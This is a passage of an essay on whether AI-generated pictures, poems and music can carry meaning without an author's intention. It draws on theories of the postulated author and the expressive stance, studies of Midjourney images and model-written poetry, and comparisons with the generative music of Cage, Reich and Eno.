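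Vlaad favors the postulated author instead, an author whom readers imagine in order to interpret a text. The argument starts with rocks that the wind has arranged into a verse of Shakespeare, much like the poem on the beach. On the ground, the rocks are an "Illusory Text," which looks like a text but isn't one. Then an artist photographs them, titles the work "Shakespeare Rocks" and presents it to the art world as something to read. The photographed verse is an "Artificial Text." The artist is the author of the photograph but only the curator of the words. Vlaad thinks that generated poems which somebody selects and publishes are also Artificial Texts, whereas *King Lear*, which had an author, is a "Traditional Text."

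Vlaad then argues that at least some Artificial Texts have fixed meanings, and that conventions of language can't fully explain them. One example is *Via: 48 Dante Variations*, in which Caroline Bergvall put 47 English translations of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* after the Italian original. The work as a whole is about translation, though no individual passage is. Another is *Death of an Author*, a detective novella that Stephen Marche produced almost entirely with models like ChatGPT. It follows a literary critic who investigates a novelist's murder and becomes involved with an AI company, so its plot reflects how it was made. Vlaad thinks readers arrive at such meanings by imagining an ideal author, who has mastered the language and has reasonable aims, and asking what that author would mean by the text.

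The examples are the weak part of this argument. Bergvall chose to set the translations side by side, presumably to make a point about translation, and Marche is a real writer who published a book about AI under that title. An actual intentionalist could explain both. The kitchen is a better test because nobody arranged it to make a point.

The idea of a postulated author explains the kitchen picture quite well. The viewer imagines a painter who chose everything in the picture and left out whatever didn't matter, without having to believe that this painter exists. Such a painter would need a reason to set out two cups and push the chair back, and the best available reason is to show that somebody who belongs in the room isn't there. Interpreting the picture as being about the price of furniture is less convincing because it implies a painter who chose less sensibly.

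The philosopher Jenefer Robinson has proposed something similar for pictures in general. On her account, people who find a picture sad take it that someone is expressing sadness in it, and an implied persona unifies what the picture expresses and makes it specific. As Brassey explains, Dominic Lopes objects that the theory wrongly gives priority to the expressions of figures in pictures. Without that assumption, Lopes sees no good reason to bring in a persona. Brassey thinks Robinson can answer this. The kitchen has no face in it to look sad, so either viewers are imagining a sad person behind the picture, or gray light and an empty chair can be sad by themselves, like the face of Kivy's St. Bernard.

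### The expressive stance

The stance that Linne recommends for AI works takes its name from Linson's *The expressive stance* (2013). Linson was responding to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance," in which people explain and predict what a thing does by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett got the idea from loggers in Maine who would say of a young spruce that "he" wanted to spread his limbs. Similarly, musicians who improvised with a machine that Linson had built often called it "he" or "she," although they knew it was a machine.

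Linson thinks that the intentional stance captures meaning that depends on shared rationality but misses an important part of art, its expressive meaning, which depends on shared experience. Charlie Parker's saxophone improvisations, for instance, came out of his life and the history of the world he was born into, and listeners understand them because they live in a shared world too. The expressive stance is meant to explain the difference between human art and present-day machine art, while leaving open that some future machine art could take a place alongside ours. Linson's later *Machine art or machine artists?* (2016) likewise distinguishes art that a person makes through a machine from art by a genuine machine artist.

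So the term now stands for two nearly opposite ideas. In Linne's use, the chair comes to express loss when somebody interprets it that way, and it takes a human artist's taste to recognize which AI works deserve this treatment. Linson's use would require that whatever produced the picture has lived in a world where people die and leave chairs empty. A diffusion model hasn't, so the chair would lack expressive meaning however natural it is to see loss in it.

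### Generated pictures of the finding of Moses

van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah (2025), in *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination*, looked for symbolism in actual generated pictures. They used Midjourney, an image generator, to make 417 pictures of the scene in Exodus in which Pharaoh's daughter finds the baby Moses in a basket on the Nile. Most of their prompts contained the Bible passage itself, in one of several translations, and some named a style, such as Salvador Dalí's or LEGO's. They then selected 50 pictures and compared them with images from a Google search and with 14 older works, the earliest from about 1190.

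Some of the generated pictures seemed symbolic. A tiny basket on a vast river suggested vulnerability and protection, and the reeds could stand for God's concealment of the child. Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah concluded that when viewers perceive such depth, "we can only localize it in the observer, not in the author." They had to generate many pictures before finding one with such a symbol, which suggested to them that the symbols appeared at random.

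Their main contrast was with a version Nicolas Poussin painted in 1651. Poussin dressed Moses's mother in blue, the Virgin Mary's color, and made the baby resemble the infant Christ in his own Adoration scenes. The composition recalls a painting of Christ healing the blind that he had made for the same patron a year earlier. These choices fit the traditional Christian idea that Moses prefigured Christ. Accuracy didn't distinguish Poussin's work from Midjourney's, though, since Midjourney added men to a scene that traditionally has only women, and Poussin put a European landscape beside the Nile.

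The comparison was qualitative, with no panel of viewers and no count of how often symbols appeared, and Poussin sets a high standard. The rarity of symbols suggests that Midjourney didn't produce them on purpose, but a symbol that does appear may still belong to the picture. Anyone who knows there's a baby in the basket can see that it looks vulnerable on such a big river, and the baby was in the prompt. So it seems premature to place the meaning "in the observer" in this example, and Wimsatt and Beardsley would say that everyone can see the evidence for it in the picture.

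In a Poussin painting, a blue dress alone could be chance, but the dress, the baby and the composition all point to the same idea, and his other paintings help support that reading. A generated picture could also contain a blue dress, but it has no other paintings by the same artist to support the reading.

### What makes one reading better than another

Wimsatt and Beardsley answered this without relying on the author, using four lines by John Donne as their example. In "A Valediction: Forbidding Mourning," the moving of the earth brings harms and fears, while the "trepidation of the spheres," though far greater, is innocent. A critic who knew about Donne's interest in the new astronomy took the moving earth to be the planet orbiting the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought it was an earthquake, because an earthquake is violent, like the floods of tears and tempests of sighs earlier in the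 poem, while an orbit is smooth. People also reckon up what the movement "did and meant," so it must be over, and the earth is still orbiting. They thought the critic had put private evidence about Donne ahead of the English language.

Critics could argue about a generated poem in the same way. The method also applies to the picture of the kitchen. A missing person would explain both the chair and the two cups, while redecorating would explain neither. But the method can't settle whether that person has died or left for an early shift, because both readings fit the details equally well. No dictionary defines what the things in a picture mean, so ties like this are probably common.

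Vlaad adds that history limits what a work can mean. *Animal Farm* can't be an allegory of the 2016 US election, since George Orwell published it decades earlier. It's more reasonable to read Godzilla as a metaphor for nuclear weapons than to read *The War of the Worlds* that way, because such weapons didn't exist when H. G. Wells was writing. Dates can also rule out anachronistic readings of generated works, but no others. Vlaad acknowledges that there is still no test for telling which Artificial Texts have a fixed meaning and which ones audiences can reinterpret forever, so the kitchen could be either.

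Followers of Barthes can prefer some readings because they are richer or notice more of the picture. This is a legitimate standard that teachers regularly use, but it measures what the reader did with the picture. A reader could still give a rich reading of a picture that means nothing.

### Driftwood and clouds

If viewers can give the kitchen a meaning, it seems they could also give one to a cloud shaped like a chair or a piece of driftwood that resembles a grieving woman. Wimsatt and Beardsley could exclude these because no mind produced them, but that reason might exclude the kitchen as well.

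A defender of public conventions does better to reuse the reply that distinguished language models from the waves. People's pictures shaped the generator, so its kitchen has a viewpoint, lighting and objects arranged as painters and photographers arrange them, and nothing like that shaped the clouds. Even a security camera, which would record the same chair accurately, differs from the generator, because nobody built it from images in which empty chairs stand for absent people. This gives critics a reason to apply the conventions of picture-making to generated pictures but not to the sky. It doesn't guarantee that a particular chair follows a convention, because many chairs in the training pictures didn't stand for anything.

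Vlaad's answer depends on the curator. Driftwood on a beach isn't a work, but somebody can mount it, title it *Widow* and invite people to interpret it. *Art, Intention, and Everyday Psychology*, an essay in nonsite.org, discusses a work by Gustav Metzger that included a bag of trash. Trash that someone deliberately places on a museum floor works differently from ordinary trash because of what visitors imagine the artist is trying to do. This explains why the mounted driftwood has a claim to meaning and the cloud doesn't. But it gives much of the credit to the person who mounted the driftwood, so viewers are hardly supplying the meaning by themselves.

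Defenders of this view could also accept that clouds are open to interpretation in the same way as art. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and aesthetic judgment*, argue that disciplines such as art history and criticism developed the way people interpret works in museums over time, to serve certain social functions, and that it isn't an innate ability. If so, people could read driftwood like a sculpture, and the question is whether a community gains anything by extending the practice. Few people have seen much point in extending it to clouds, and they're still finding out whether it's worthwhile for generated pictures. This is probably the defenders' best reply, although it leaves the decision to a community and its habits, so it doesn't support a single viewer who sees a death in a cloud.

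### Whose period, style and career an imagined author should have

Suppose the imagined painter of the kitchen is a Danish artist of around 1900, like Vilhelm Hammershøi, who painted many bare gray rooms. The empty chair might then be mostly about stillness and light. If the viewer imagines an advertising photographer instead, somebody pushed the chair back to make an expensive kitchen look lived in. A painter whose earlier pictures all showed two people at that table would make the death almost certain. The same picture fits all three readings, and Vlaad's ideal author can't help viewers choose among them, because it has excellent language skills and reasonable intentions but no personal history.

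*Mimetic Poet* (2024) describes each output of a language model as "a statistical accumulation of individual authorial intent" from all the people whose writing went into the training data. The imagined author could then be all of those people together. But adding up intentions doesn't produce a new one. If a thousand painters each had a different reason for putting an empty chair in a kitchen, the average of those reasons isn't why a generated picture has one.

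The style of generated works may not match any period either. For *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) collected 15,018 poems from nine language models and compared them with 12,293 poems from historical collections. When the prompt didn't specify whether to rhyme, 95% of the models' poems rhymed. Among human poets, the share stayed between 84% and 91% for about three centuries, then dropped to 14% in the early twentieth century and 4% among postwar poets. Even when the prompt asked for unrhymed verse, 53% of the models' poems rhymed. When Heuser gave models the first five lines of real poems to continue, they rhymed more with older poems, but no model reproduced the full decline in rhyme.

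The training data don't seem to explain this, since the poems Heuser's tests found there didn't rhyme significantly more often than the ones that were missing. The later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant is apparently part of the cause, because a model with that training showed the tendency more strongly than its untuned version. Heuser tested models such as ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, which are now old, and newer ones may well rhyme less. Still, a reader imagining a single author for these poems would have needed someone more devoted to rhyme than the poets of any half-century in the collection. The results also count somewhat against the suggestion by Duman and colleagues that machine text is unusually open to interpretation, though a poem can rhyme predictably and still be hard to interpret.

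Heuser responds by reading generated texts historically instead of looking for an author. Heuser argues that an individual generated text lacks meaning because it lacks a history, not because it lacks an author. Critics can study the patterns across many outputs and ask what produced them. Heuser's explanation is that the models favor satisfaction over frustration and regularity over variation. The same tendency appeared when Heuser asked models which authors Random House had published in a given year, and they listed authors from marginalized groups at far above the real rates. The lists are wrong as a record of American publishing, but they are good evidence of how the models make the past look neater than it was.

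A historical critic of the kitchen picture would generate two hundred more pictures of kitchens at dawn and count how many have a single empty chair. If nearly all of them do, the system tends to produce that image. The critic might trace the tendency to stock photography or to what users preferred when the company was tuning the model, and learn something about what people currently like in a picture of a quiet room. If only this picture has one, the chair is probably an accident of the random noise the system started from.

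This approach has a big advantage over the imagined author because it deals in real causes, so learning how the picture came about only helps it. But it partly answers a different question. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman describe reading a work as a "symptom of the cultural conditions" that influenced it, and a symptom doesn't have to be about anything, just as measles spots aren't about measles. The viewer who saw a death in the kitchen wanted to understand the picture, but the historical critic can mostly tell them about the industry that produced it.

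### Knowing that the author is a fiction

People who imagine an author for a generated picture usually know that the author is imaginary. The defenders' best reply is that interpretations of imaginary people can still be right or wrong. Jane Eyre never existed, but a reader can be mistaken about why she leaves Mr. Rochester. Wimsatt and Beardsley told readers to attribute the thoughts in a poem to its dramatic speaker, and to bring in the poet only as a matter of biography. Viewers could treat an imagined painter in much the same way. The claim that "someone who painted this on purpose would have meant that a person is missing" can be true even if nobody painted the picture.

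There is some evidence that readers don't need to know who the author is. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports that trained readers did no better than chance at telling machine poems from human ones, and that they could find the poems coherent without knowing who wrote them. It concludes that authorship may affect a poem's meaning but isn't necessary for appreciating it. However, those readers didn't know the poems' origin and may have been imagining a poet as they read. The study therefore shows that people can start interpreting a poem without knowing about its author, but not whether their interpretation lasts once they learn there was none. Experiments with labels and interpretive captions can test that.

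The comparison with Jane Eyre is also imperfect, because Charlotte Brontë decided what Jane was like and gave readers the evidence. Nobody did this for the painter of the kitchen, so viewers have to invent the painter and then interpret the picture by their invention. They also have less reason to keep looking at a detail they can't explain. In a Poussin, the detail is probably there for a purpose, but in the kitchen it could always have just come out that way, and that is usually a good explanation. The reading of the chair is still reasonable because the cups support it, but a reading that depends on one odd shadow by the window probably isn't.

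Other responses depend on the painter being real. Wimsatt and Beardsley contrasted poems with practical messages, which succeed only if we correctly infer the intention, and people often want a picture to be a little of both. A viewer who learns that the picture of the kitchen was generated can still think it is about absence. But if she felt less alone because the painter had evidently lost somebody too, she has lost her reason for feeling that way.

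## Intention in earlier generative and ambient music

Nobody chose where the chair in the generated kitchen would stand, but music that people have admired for decades also contains details that nobody chose. Coin tosses fixed the notes in some of John Cage's piano pieces. On Brian Eno's album *Ambient 1: Music for Airports* (1978), tape loops of different lengths determined when one sung note would meet another. Hardly anyone concludes that these works are meaningless or have no author. If a system could fix the details there without removing the intention, perhaps an AI generator can too, but that depends on what the composers did choose.

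The most widely cited definition of generative art was proposed in 2003 by Philip Galanter, an artist and theorist. In *Generative Art Theory*, Galanter (2016) restates it as art in which the artist uses a system, such as a computer program, a machine or a set of rules in ordinary language, that is "set into motion with some degree of autonomy" and produces the work or contributes to it. Autonomy here means only that nobody controls the system from moment to moment, as with a robot that steers itself.

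Under Galanter's definition, following a rule doesn't by itself make a work generative. The Italian artist Piero Manzoni painted only in white, but still made every painting by hand. Galanter also excludes Eno's *Oblique Strategies*, a deck of cards with advice for artists who are stuck, because the artist decides what to do about the card. Tape loops and AI generators both meet the definition. But it assumes an artist who sets the system going, so we can't use it to determine whether there is one.

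### Cage's coins

Cage composed *Music of Changes* (1951) using the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. A person who consults it tosses three coins six times to arrive at one of 64 figures. Cage filled charts of 64 places with sounds, silences, durations and so on, and tossed coins to choose which to use next. He wrote down the results, so pianists play the same notes every time.

He did this to keep his own taste and memory out of the music. He wanted a B flat to come to him "of itself," and he thought a composer who controls nothing can't make a mistake, because any result is as good as any other. He wondered in print why people called him a composer "if all I do is ask questions."

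According to Follett's *Error, Intention, Contingency, Cage*, an essay in nonsite.org, Cage "intends not to intend" but fails. His intention moved to an earlier stage of the work. He chose the materials and invented the procedure before letting it run, as someone might make a deck of cards before shuffling it.

Follett adds that nobody can hear that a note came from a coin toss. Early audiences thought *Music of Changes* sounded much like the music of Pierre Boulez and Anton Webern, who organized their notes by strict systems. Cage's 1952 article explaining his method drew attention to everything he had done on purpose. Follett also argues that two decisions are always intentional, the decision to begin a work and the decision to accept everything in it by signing, publishing or performing it. If a cat walks across a wet painting and the painter leaves the paw prints there, the prints are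 ultimately intentional.

This argument is convincing about the piece as a whole. Cage had a categorial intention, since he meant to write a piano piece, and arguably a semantic one, since he wanted people to hear sounds as just sounds. But it's a stretch to say that he intended any particular B flat, because he could accept a note without having a reason for it.

If we ask Anscombe's question "why?" about a note in *Music of Changes*, we get only a cause, which is how the coins fell. But Cage had a reason for using coins: he wanted to keep his taste out of the music. For the chair in the kitchen, the corresponding question is why random noise affected the picture at all, and the answer is that diffusion models start from noise and users like variety. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they have nothing to do with kitchens, absence, or what a picture ought to be.

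### LeWitt's instructions and Reich's loops

The American artist Sol LeWitt did something similar with wall drawings. His instructions for *Wall Drawing #118* (1971) tell the drafters to place fifty points at random, spread evenly over the wall, and to connect them all with straight lines. Connecting every pair takes 1,225 lines (50 × 49 ÷ 2). LeWitt set the number of lines but not their positions, so each team produces a different drawing. He had written in 1967 that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art." Galanter asks whether the art is the typed sheet, the words on it, the drawing on the wall or all of these together, and leaves the question open.

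LeWitt's written instructions contain nearly everything that matters about the drawing, so someone who has read them but never seen the wall already understands the work fairly well. A prompt such as "a kitchen at dawn" looks similar, but someone who has read it knows nothing about the chair in the resulting image. The people who carried out LeWitt's instructions also knew whose drawing they were making and could ask him what he meant by "evenly."

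The composer Steve Reich disliked that listeners couldn't hear Cage's procedures. In a 1968 essay, "Music as a Gradual Process," he said he wanted processes that people could follow by ear. His tape piece *It's Gonna Rain* (1965) had already used such a process. Reich recorded a San Francisco street preacher's sermon on Noah's flood, made a loop of the words "It's gonna rain," and played identical copies on two machines at once. The machines ran at slightly different speeds, so the copies drifted out of sync.

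Eno remembers the loop as about 0.8 seconds long. If one machine ran a tenth of a percent faster than the other, its copy would gain 0.0008 seconds on each pass and be a whole loop ahead after a thousand passes, or about 13 minutes. In between, the voice turns into an echo, then a round, and then something stranger. Eno (1996) said in *Generative Music*, a talk in San Francisco, that after several minutes he heard the birds on the tape and also thousands of trumpets that weren't on it. Reich chose the words and the process, but he almost certainly didn't choose the trumpets Eno heard. Eno came to think that the composer was "Steve Reich and my brain," as he told the *New York Times* podcast host Ezra Klein in October 2025.

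### The loops in "Music for Airports"

Eno's early systems also used tape. For *Discreet Music* (1975), he ran one tape through two recorders several feet apart. The first recorded what he played, the second played it back when the tape reached it, and he fed that sound back into the first. At a tape speed of 7½ inches per second, five feet of tape would delay a note by eight seconds. Each phrase repeated, a little fainter each time, under the ones that followed. Eno chose the phrases and the delay, and the system produced the overlaps.

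*Music for Airports* dropped the echo and used loops of unequal length. For the track "2/1," three women and Eno sang single long notes, and each note went onto its own loop. The tape was so long that it ran around aluminum chairs in the German producer Conny Plank's studio. Eno said that one note repeated every 23½ seconds, another every 25⅞ seconds "or something," and a third every 29 15/16 seconds "or something." The piece has six such elements.

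To find out when the three loops he described would line up again, it helps to count in sixteenths of a second, which makes the lengths 376, 414 and 479. The loops realign after the smallest number of sixteenths that all three lengths divide:

$$\operatorname{lcm}(376,\,414,\,479)=37{,}281{,}528 \text{ sixteenths}=2{,}330{,}095.5 \text{ seconds}\approx 27 \text{ days}$$

The two shorter loops line up every 81 minutes, but because 479 is prime, adding the third loop makes the time until all three line up 479 times as long. The shortest loop plays 99,153 times in that period. The track on the album lasts about eight minutes, roughly one five-thousandth of the full cycle.

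The time the loops take to realign depends heavily on their exact lengths. Rounding the two longer loops to the nearest half second reduces it to about five hours, while adding a fourth loop of 31 3/16 seconds raises it to almost 37 years. Eno (1996), in *Music of the Future*, an article for *The Independent*, wrote that his loops might have taken several years to fall back into sync, which is quite possible with six of them. In the talk he called the lengths "incommensurable," but strictly that would mean the loops never realign, and loops measured in sixteenths of a second always do. In practice, tape stretches and motor speeds vary, so nobody could have observed the exact realignment.

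Eno chose the singers, the notes, the lengths of the loops, and which eight minutes to release. He didn't plan for two particular notes to coincide four minutes in, but he presumably picked notes he would be happy to hear in any combination. A host who invites six people because they'll get along intends a pleasant evening without planning the conversation. Eno seems to have intended a range of outcomes in the same way, including many he would never hear.

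### From tape to software, and Eno's gardener

Eno had always wished that he could sell the system itself instead of a few minutes of its output. In 1995 a small English company called Sseyo sent him a CD of music made with its program Koan, which let him do that. A composer using Koan sets about 150 parameters for things like scale, harmony, tempo and vibrato, and most of them are probabilities. If the composer gives each note of the scale a weight $w_i$, for example, the chance that the program plays that note is

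$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In Koan, a fifth with a weight of 20 will turn up twenty times as often as a flat fifth with a weight of 1. After listening to one of his Koan pieces for a couple of hundred hours, Eno could still be surprised by a strange harmony that occurred only under particular conditions. He asked his audience whether the composer was himself, the person who bought the system or the people who wrote the software, and didn't answer. A fair answer might be that the programmers decided what could have a weight, the buyer decided when to start the music, and Eno set the weights, which account for most of the differences between Koan pieces.

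*77 Million Paintings* (2006) applied the idea to pictures. Its software slowly overlays up to four at a time from a stock of 296 that Eno made. There are about 313 million ways to pick four pictures out of 296, so the program presumably didn't allow every set. Seeing 77 million combinations at one a minute would take about 146 years, so Eno can have seen hardly any of the paintings made from his own pictures.

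*Reflection* (2017) was released as a 54-minute recording and as an app that plays indefinitely and changes its harmony with the time of day. In his notes for it, Eno described choosing sounds and scales, passing them to a set of algorithms, and listening for days and weeks while he adjusted both. He compared this to gardening. In *A Breath of Fresh Air With Brian Eno*, he told Klein that an architect like Frank Lloyd Wright has the whole house in mind, down to the teaspoons, before anyone builds it, whereas a gardener plants some seeds, sees which ones do well and plants them differently next year.

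Cage accepted whatever his coin tosses produced in *Music of Changes*, but Eno revises his systems after hearing the results. If *Reflection* produced an ugly hour, Eno would call it a fault and change a rule. Follett points out that error depends on intention, since a D is only a wrong note if the player meant to play something else. By that standard, Eno's systems contain much more intention than *Music of Changes*, although a listener might find them just as random.

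### Ambient music as a setting

Eno traced his interest in quiet, half-heard music to an accident. In January 1975 he was stuck in bed after an injury, and a friend left a record of harp music playing so softly that it mixed with the sound of the rain outside. He couldn't get up to change the volume, and he began to hear the music as part of the room. In his notes for *Music for Airports*, he wrote that ambient music must be "as ignorable as it is interesting." He told Klein that he doesn't want the music to have an edge, so that listeners can't be sure whether a sound belongs to it or to the world around them.

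Listening to this music is different from reading a poem. A traveler who thinks of her sister when she hears two of the notes meet has neither decoded nor misread anything. It makes more sense to ask whether the music suits the place. Eno had thought of the album in an airport near Cologne that was playing loud disco, and he wanted music that could survive interruptions and wouldn't drown out announcements. He was still thinking along these lines in October 2026. WGAU's *Brian Eno on relaunching Opal Records, 'Music for Airports,' AI and Palestine* (2026), an Associated Press interview, reports that he was considering a 12-album set of "utilitarian music" for cleaning the house or reading a book.

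But a setting can still have a point. Klein said that "2/1" was one of the holiest pieces of music he had ever heard, and connected it with the thought of death that comes to him during a rough takeoff. Eno replied that he used to be very frightened of flying, and had wanted to make music that left people less worried about dying. So Klein seems to have understood something Eno meant by the piece, even though Eno hadn't intended any of the particular combinations of notes. Klein knew the album's title and its famous liner notes, however, and these may have influenced him. They also discussed "Cmon," a track by Eno and the producer Fred Again. Klein found it enormously comforting, while Eno heard melancholy in it. Eno said "that's lovely" and didn't correct him.

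Generated music probably loses least from a lack of intention when people use it this way. A track for cleaning the house works whether or not anyone intended its notes. Klein brought up streaming playlists organized by mood, which AI generators could fill at almost no cost, and called the result "music as Xanax." Eno admitted feeling some responsibility for it. The kitchen is a harder case because the viewer took the chair as a sign of something rather than as part of a mood, and ambient music mostly doesn't offer signs of that kind.

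### Eno on AI generators

Eno's fullest verdict on AI generators is in *The AI We Deserve* (Morozov and Eno, 2024), a *Boston Review* forum from December 2024. He wrote that "intentions matter" and that people care where a thing came from and why it came into existence. They feel differently, he wrote, about an orchestra in a concert hall than about a kid in a bedroom who makes the same music with good samples.

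Eno compared the generators to Samuel Johnson's dog that walks on its hind legs, which impresses us by walking at all rather than by walking well. It has no intentionality and doesn't "know" what it's doing. Eno had tried several programs for making songs and pictures, and they both intrigued and bored him. Using them was "like getting the postcard instead of the holiday." But he thought AI tools could help artists by spotting patterns in their work and nudging them somewhere unfamiliar. Cruder devices had done that for him, including randomizers and Markov chains. A Markov chain chooses each item according to what usually follows the one before.

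Eno's later remarks are similar. In 2025, Klein asked him whether "generative" means the same in "generative music" and "generative AI," and Eno thought it did. He said his own techniques were much simpler and that "mad billionaires" didn't own them. Still, whatever he tried to make with ChatGPT came out the color of "munge," his childhood word for the purplish brown his paint water turned every day, whichever colors he used. A year later, he told the AP that he was "fascinated by the possibility of working with" AI and that his problem was with the people who own it.

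The remark about the dog can't be the whole explanation, because a tape loop doesn't know what it's doing either. In *Music for Airports*, Eno supplied that knowledge. If AI generators are worse, the reason must be either what the people around them do or the materials. The munge complaint is about materials. Six sung notes stay distinct however they overlap, whereas the output of a model trained on nearly everything can drift toward the average of it. Eno also asked why a system that takes "the next most probable step" should ever produce anything surprising. This is less persuasive, because Koan was also weighted toward probable notes, and language models, like Koan, usually pick at random among the likely options.

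### How much AI generators have in common with the older systems

There is a good case that AI generators continue this tradition. Both Koan and a language model turn weights into probabilities and then choose at random according to them. Galanter observes that people generally accept the unforeseen results of Cage's methods as artistically expressive, and argues that digital work can be expressive in the same way, however unpredictable it is. Cage is an odd example for this argument, since he was trying hard not to express himself. Eno is a better one because he wanted his systems to produce a certain feeling.

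Imitation isn't new either. In the best-known of the eighteenth-century dice games, a roll of two dice determines which of 11 versions of each bar goes into a 16-bar minuet. That allows up to 11¹⁶, or about 46 quadrillion, minuets, and they sound as if somebody had composed them. Galanter recounts that in 1957 researchers used Markov chains to gather statistics from existing scores, then used those statistics to generate new music in the same style. Today's generators use recognizably the same method on a far larger scale. The Koan CD also had imitations on it, by Sseyo staff who followed Eno's music. Eno thought a couple of their pieces were rather better than anything he had recently done in his own style.

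Some musicians have used trained models much as Eno used Koan. For *Proto* (2019), Holly Herndon and her collaborators trained a model on recordings of their own voices and worked its output into the album. They knew the source material and chose by ear what to keep, so there seems to be no reason to credit Eno with an intention but not them.

Most generated pictures are made differently. Eno made or chose everything that went into his loops and his 296 pictures. The person who typed "a kitchen at dawn" doesn't know which pictures of kitchens the model was trained on, and the engineers couldn't have looked at more than a small fraction of them. Borrowed material isn't a problem in itself. For *Empty Words* (1974), Cage took the roughly two million words of Henry David Thoreau's journal and used chance operations to cut them into phrases, syllables and finally single letters. Follett notes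 that a letter "h" in the text comes from a passage about a hawk that Thoreau saw on July 8, 1854, and that the letter means something different to an audience that knows about the journal. Cage told his audience about the journal, but nobody can tell viewers where the chair in the generated kitchen came from.

An AI generator's rules are also harder to know. Reich's process fits in a sentence, and a listener who knows the process can hear it at work. Eno could read and change all 150 of Koan's settings. The engineers behind an AI generator know how they trained it, but it has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them do. Eno couldn't predict his systems either, so the difference lies in how well people can know the rules. That difference affects what a work can be about. Hans Haacke's *Condensation Cube*, a sealed transparent box in which water condenses and runs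 down the walls, is about the process it contains. Galanter contrasts this with animated films in which software grows the trees. The audience never learns about the software, and the films aren't about it. The generated kitchen is like those films in this respect.

Companies adjust their image generators to what people like, so they do shape the output to some extent. But they do it for every possible picture at once, while Eno spent weeks listening to *Reflection* to get one piece right. Nobody gave that kind of attention to, for example, making a picture of a kitchen convey grief.

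The biggest difference between earlier generative music and the output of AI generators may be in what the results resemble. Eno's example of the simplest generative music is a wind chime. Somebody picks five pitches and the wind plays them, and no one who hears the chime thinks it is grieving, but a generated ballad in a cracked voice sounds exactly as if the singer is. Follett thinks the layered wordplay of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* could never have come about at random, while *Empty Words* loses its richness of meaning along with its design. AI generators don't fit this contrast, because the two cups and the chair in the kitchen go together as a painter's details would, though no person put them together. Older systems seldom produced parts that went together this well unless a composer had already written them to fit, as in the dice minuets.

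This is a real break, but it doesn't show that generated work is worse. Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, a blog post that borrows some of Eno's vocabulary, calls the output of large models blander than human art and better at imitation than innovation. That may be true of the popular products it discusses, but blandness is a different fault from lack of intention, since plenty of bland music is entirely intentional.

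Suppose somebody asks a music generator for slow, wordless voices to play in an airport, and by chance the result is identical to "2/1." Passengers would find it just as calming, and if Klein heard it, he would probably think about death again. But the track would come from a request by somebody who wanted music for an airport and who may have listened to a dozen other tracks before keeping this one, whereas "2/1" came from someone who had been afraid of flying, sat in a terminal full of bad disco, and kept working on tape loops until they helped.

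## Whether people who prompt and select supply the intention

The person who wanted music for an airport and kept one track out of a dozen did choose something, even if Eno chose much more. Many people who use AI generators think such choices are enough to supply the intention. On this view, the generator is an instrument or a material, and its user is the one who means something by the result, as a violinist can mean something by a sad melody. The Canadian artist Paul Freeman, who spent the summer of 2026 making pictures with an AI generator, compares it to paint, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary Public Library’s AI artist’s controversial residency draws to a close* (2026).

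Comparing an AI generator to a violin overstates the user's control, since a violinist decides on every note, while the user chooses only some features of the work and discovers the rest once it is generated.

### From the idea to the viewer

Suppose a woman wants a picture about how her hometown has emptied out, and she asks an AI generator for "an outdoor swimming pool in autumn." The first results look like vacation ads, so she adds "drained, cracked tiles." She rejects about twenty pictures, some for being too gloomy, and keeps one in which the ladder stops well short of the floor. Then she paints out a deck chair and hangs the picture in a café under the title *Season Ticket*.

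She could intend something at every stage. Her request set the subject, and her revision and rejections steered the tone. Painting out the chair was the kind of direct decision any painter makes. The two-word title strongly affects how viewers interpret the picture, much as the titles did for Danto's red squares.

*On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes this process as a chain of interpretations in which the user expresses an intention in a prompt, the generator interprets the prompt and makes an image, and a viewer interprets the image. The paper draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign, the thing it stands for and somebody's interpretation of it always go together.

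Meaning can get lost at each step. The woman's prompt mentions a pool but not a town. A generator may also render literally what the user meant as a symbol. Jiang and Chen give the example of a prompt that asks for something "in the spirit of Guernica," Picasso's painting of a bombed town. A picture with gray, broken figures but no sense of outrage would fail to convey what the user meant. A customer in the café may then think the woman's picture is about the cost of repairing tiles. Meaning can also enter along the way. The woman didn't ask for a short ladder, but a viewer may well take it to mean that people can't get out.

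Jiang and Chen define the quality of the whole exchange as

$$Q=-\Delta\!\left(o^{(1)},\,o^{(N)}\right)$$

where $o^{(1)}$ is what the user meant at the start, $o^{(N)}$ is the content at the end of the chain, and $\Delta$ is the distance between them. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so in practice a person or a program has to estimate both from the prompt and the image. Their own program, SemJudge, agreed with human judges more closely than earlier measures did. Those mostly check whether an image looks good or matches the words of the prompt.

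But the formula counts every change as a loss. If the woman notices the ladder and decides that her picture is about the people who stayed, the score falls because she has moved away from her first idea. Painters often change their minds in this way. An intention can form while someone is looking at results, so the first prompt isn't the only place to find it.

### Chiang's count and the comparison with cameras

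Chiang thinks a prompt leaves far too much undecided. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he describes art as "something that results from making a lot of choices." A writer chooses nearly every word, so, to oversimplify, a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt takes about 100. If a generator turns that prompt into a 10,000-word story, the user hasn't made the other 9,900 choices. Chiang thinks the program makes them either by averaging what other writers chose, which is bland, or by copying one writer's style, which is derivative. The user may not even have chosen all the words in the prompt, because language models now expand people's prompts before the image is generated, as with the cat and the otter.

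The numbers can't be the whole argument, because a haiku has about a dozen words and a dull report has thousands. Chiang's more important claim is that art requires choices at every scale, and that the small ones matter as much as the large ones. He mentions people who offer novelists a great idea for a book in return for half the proceeds. They think writing the sentences is a nuisance, but the sentences are much of what makes even a thriller work.

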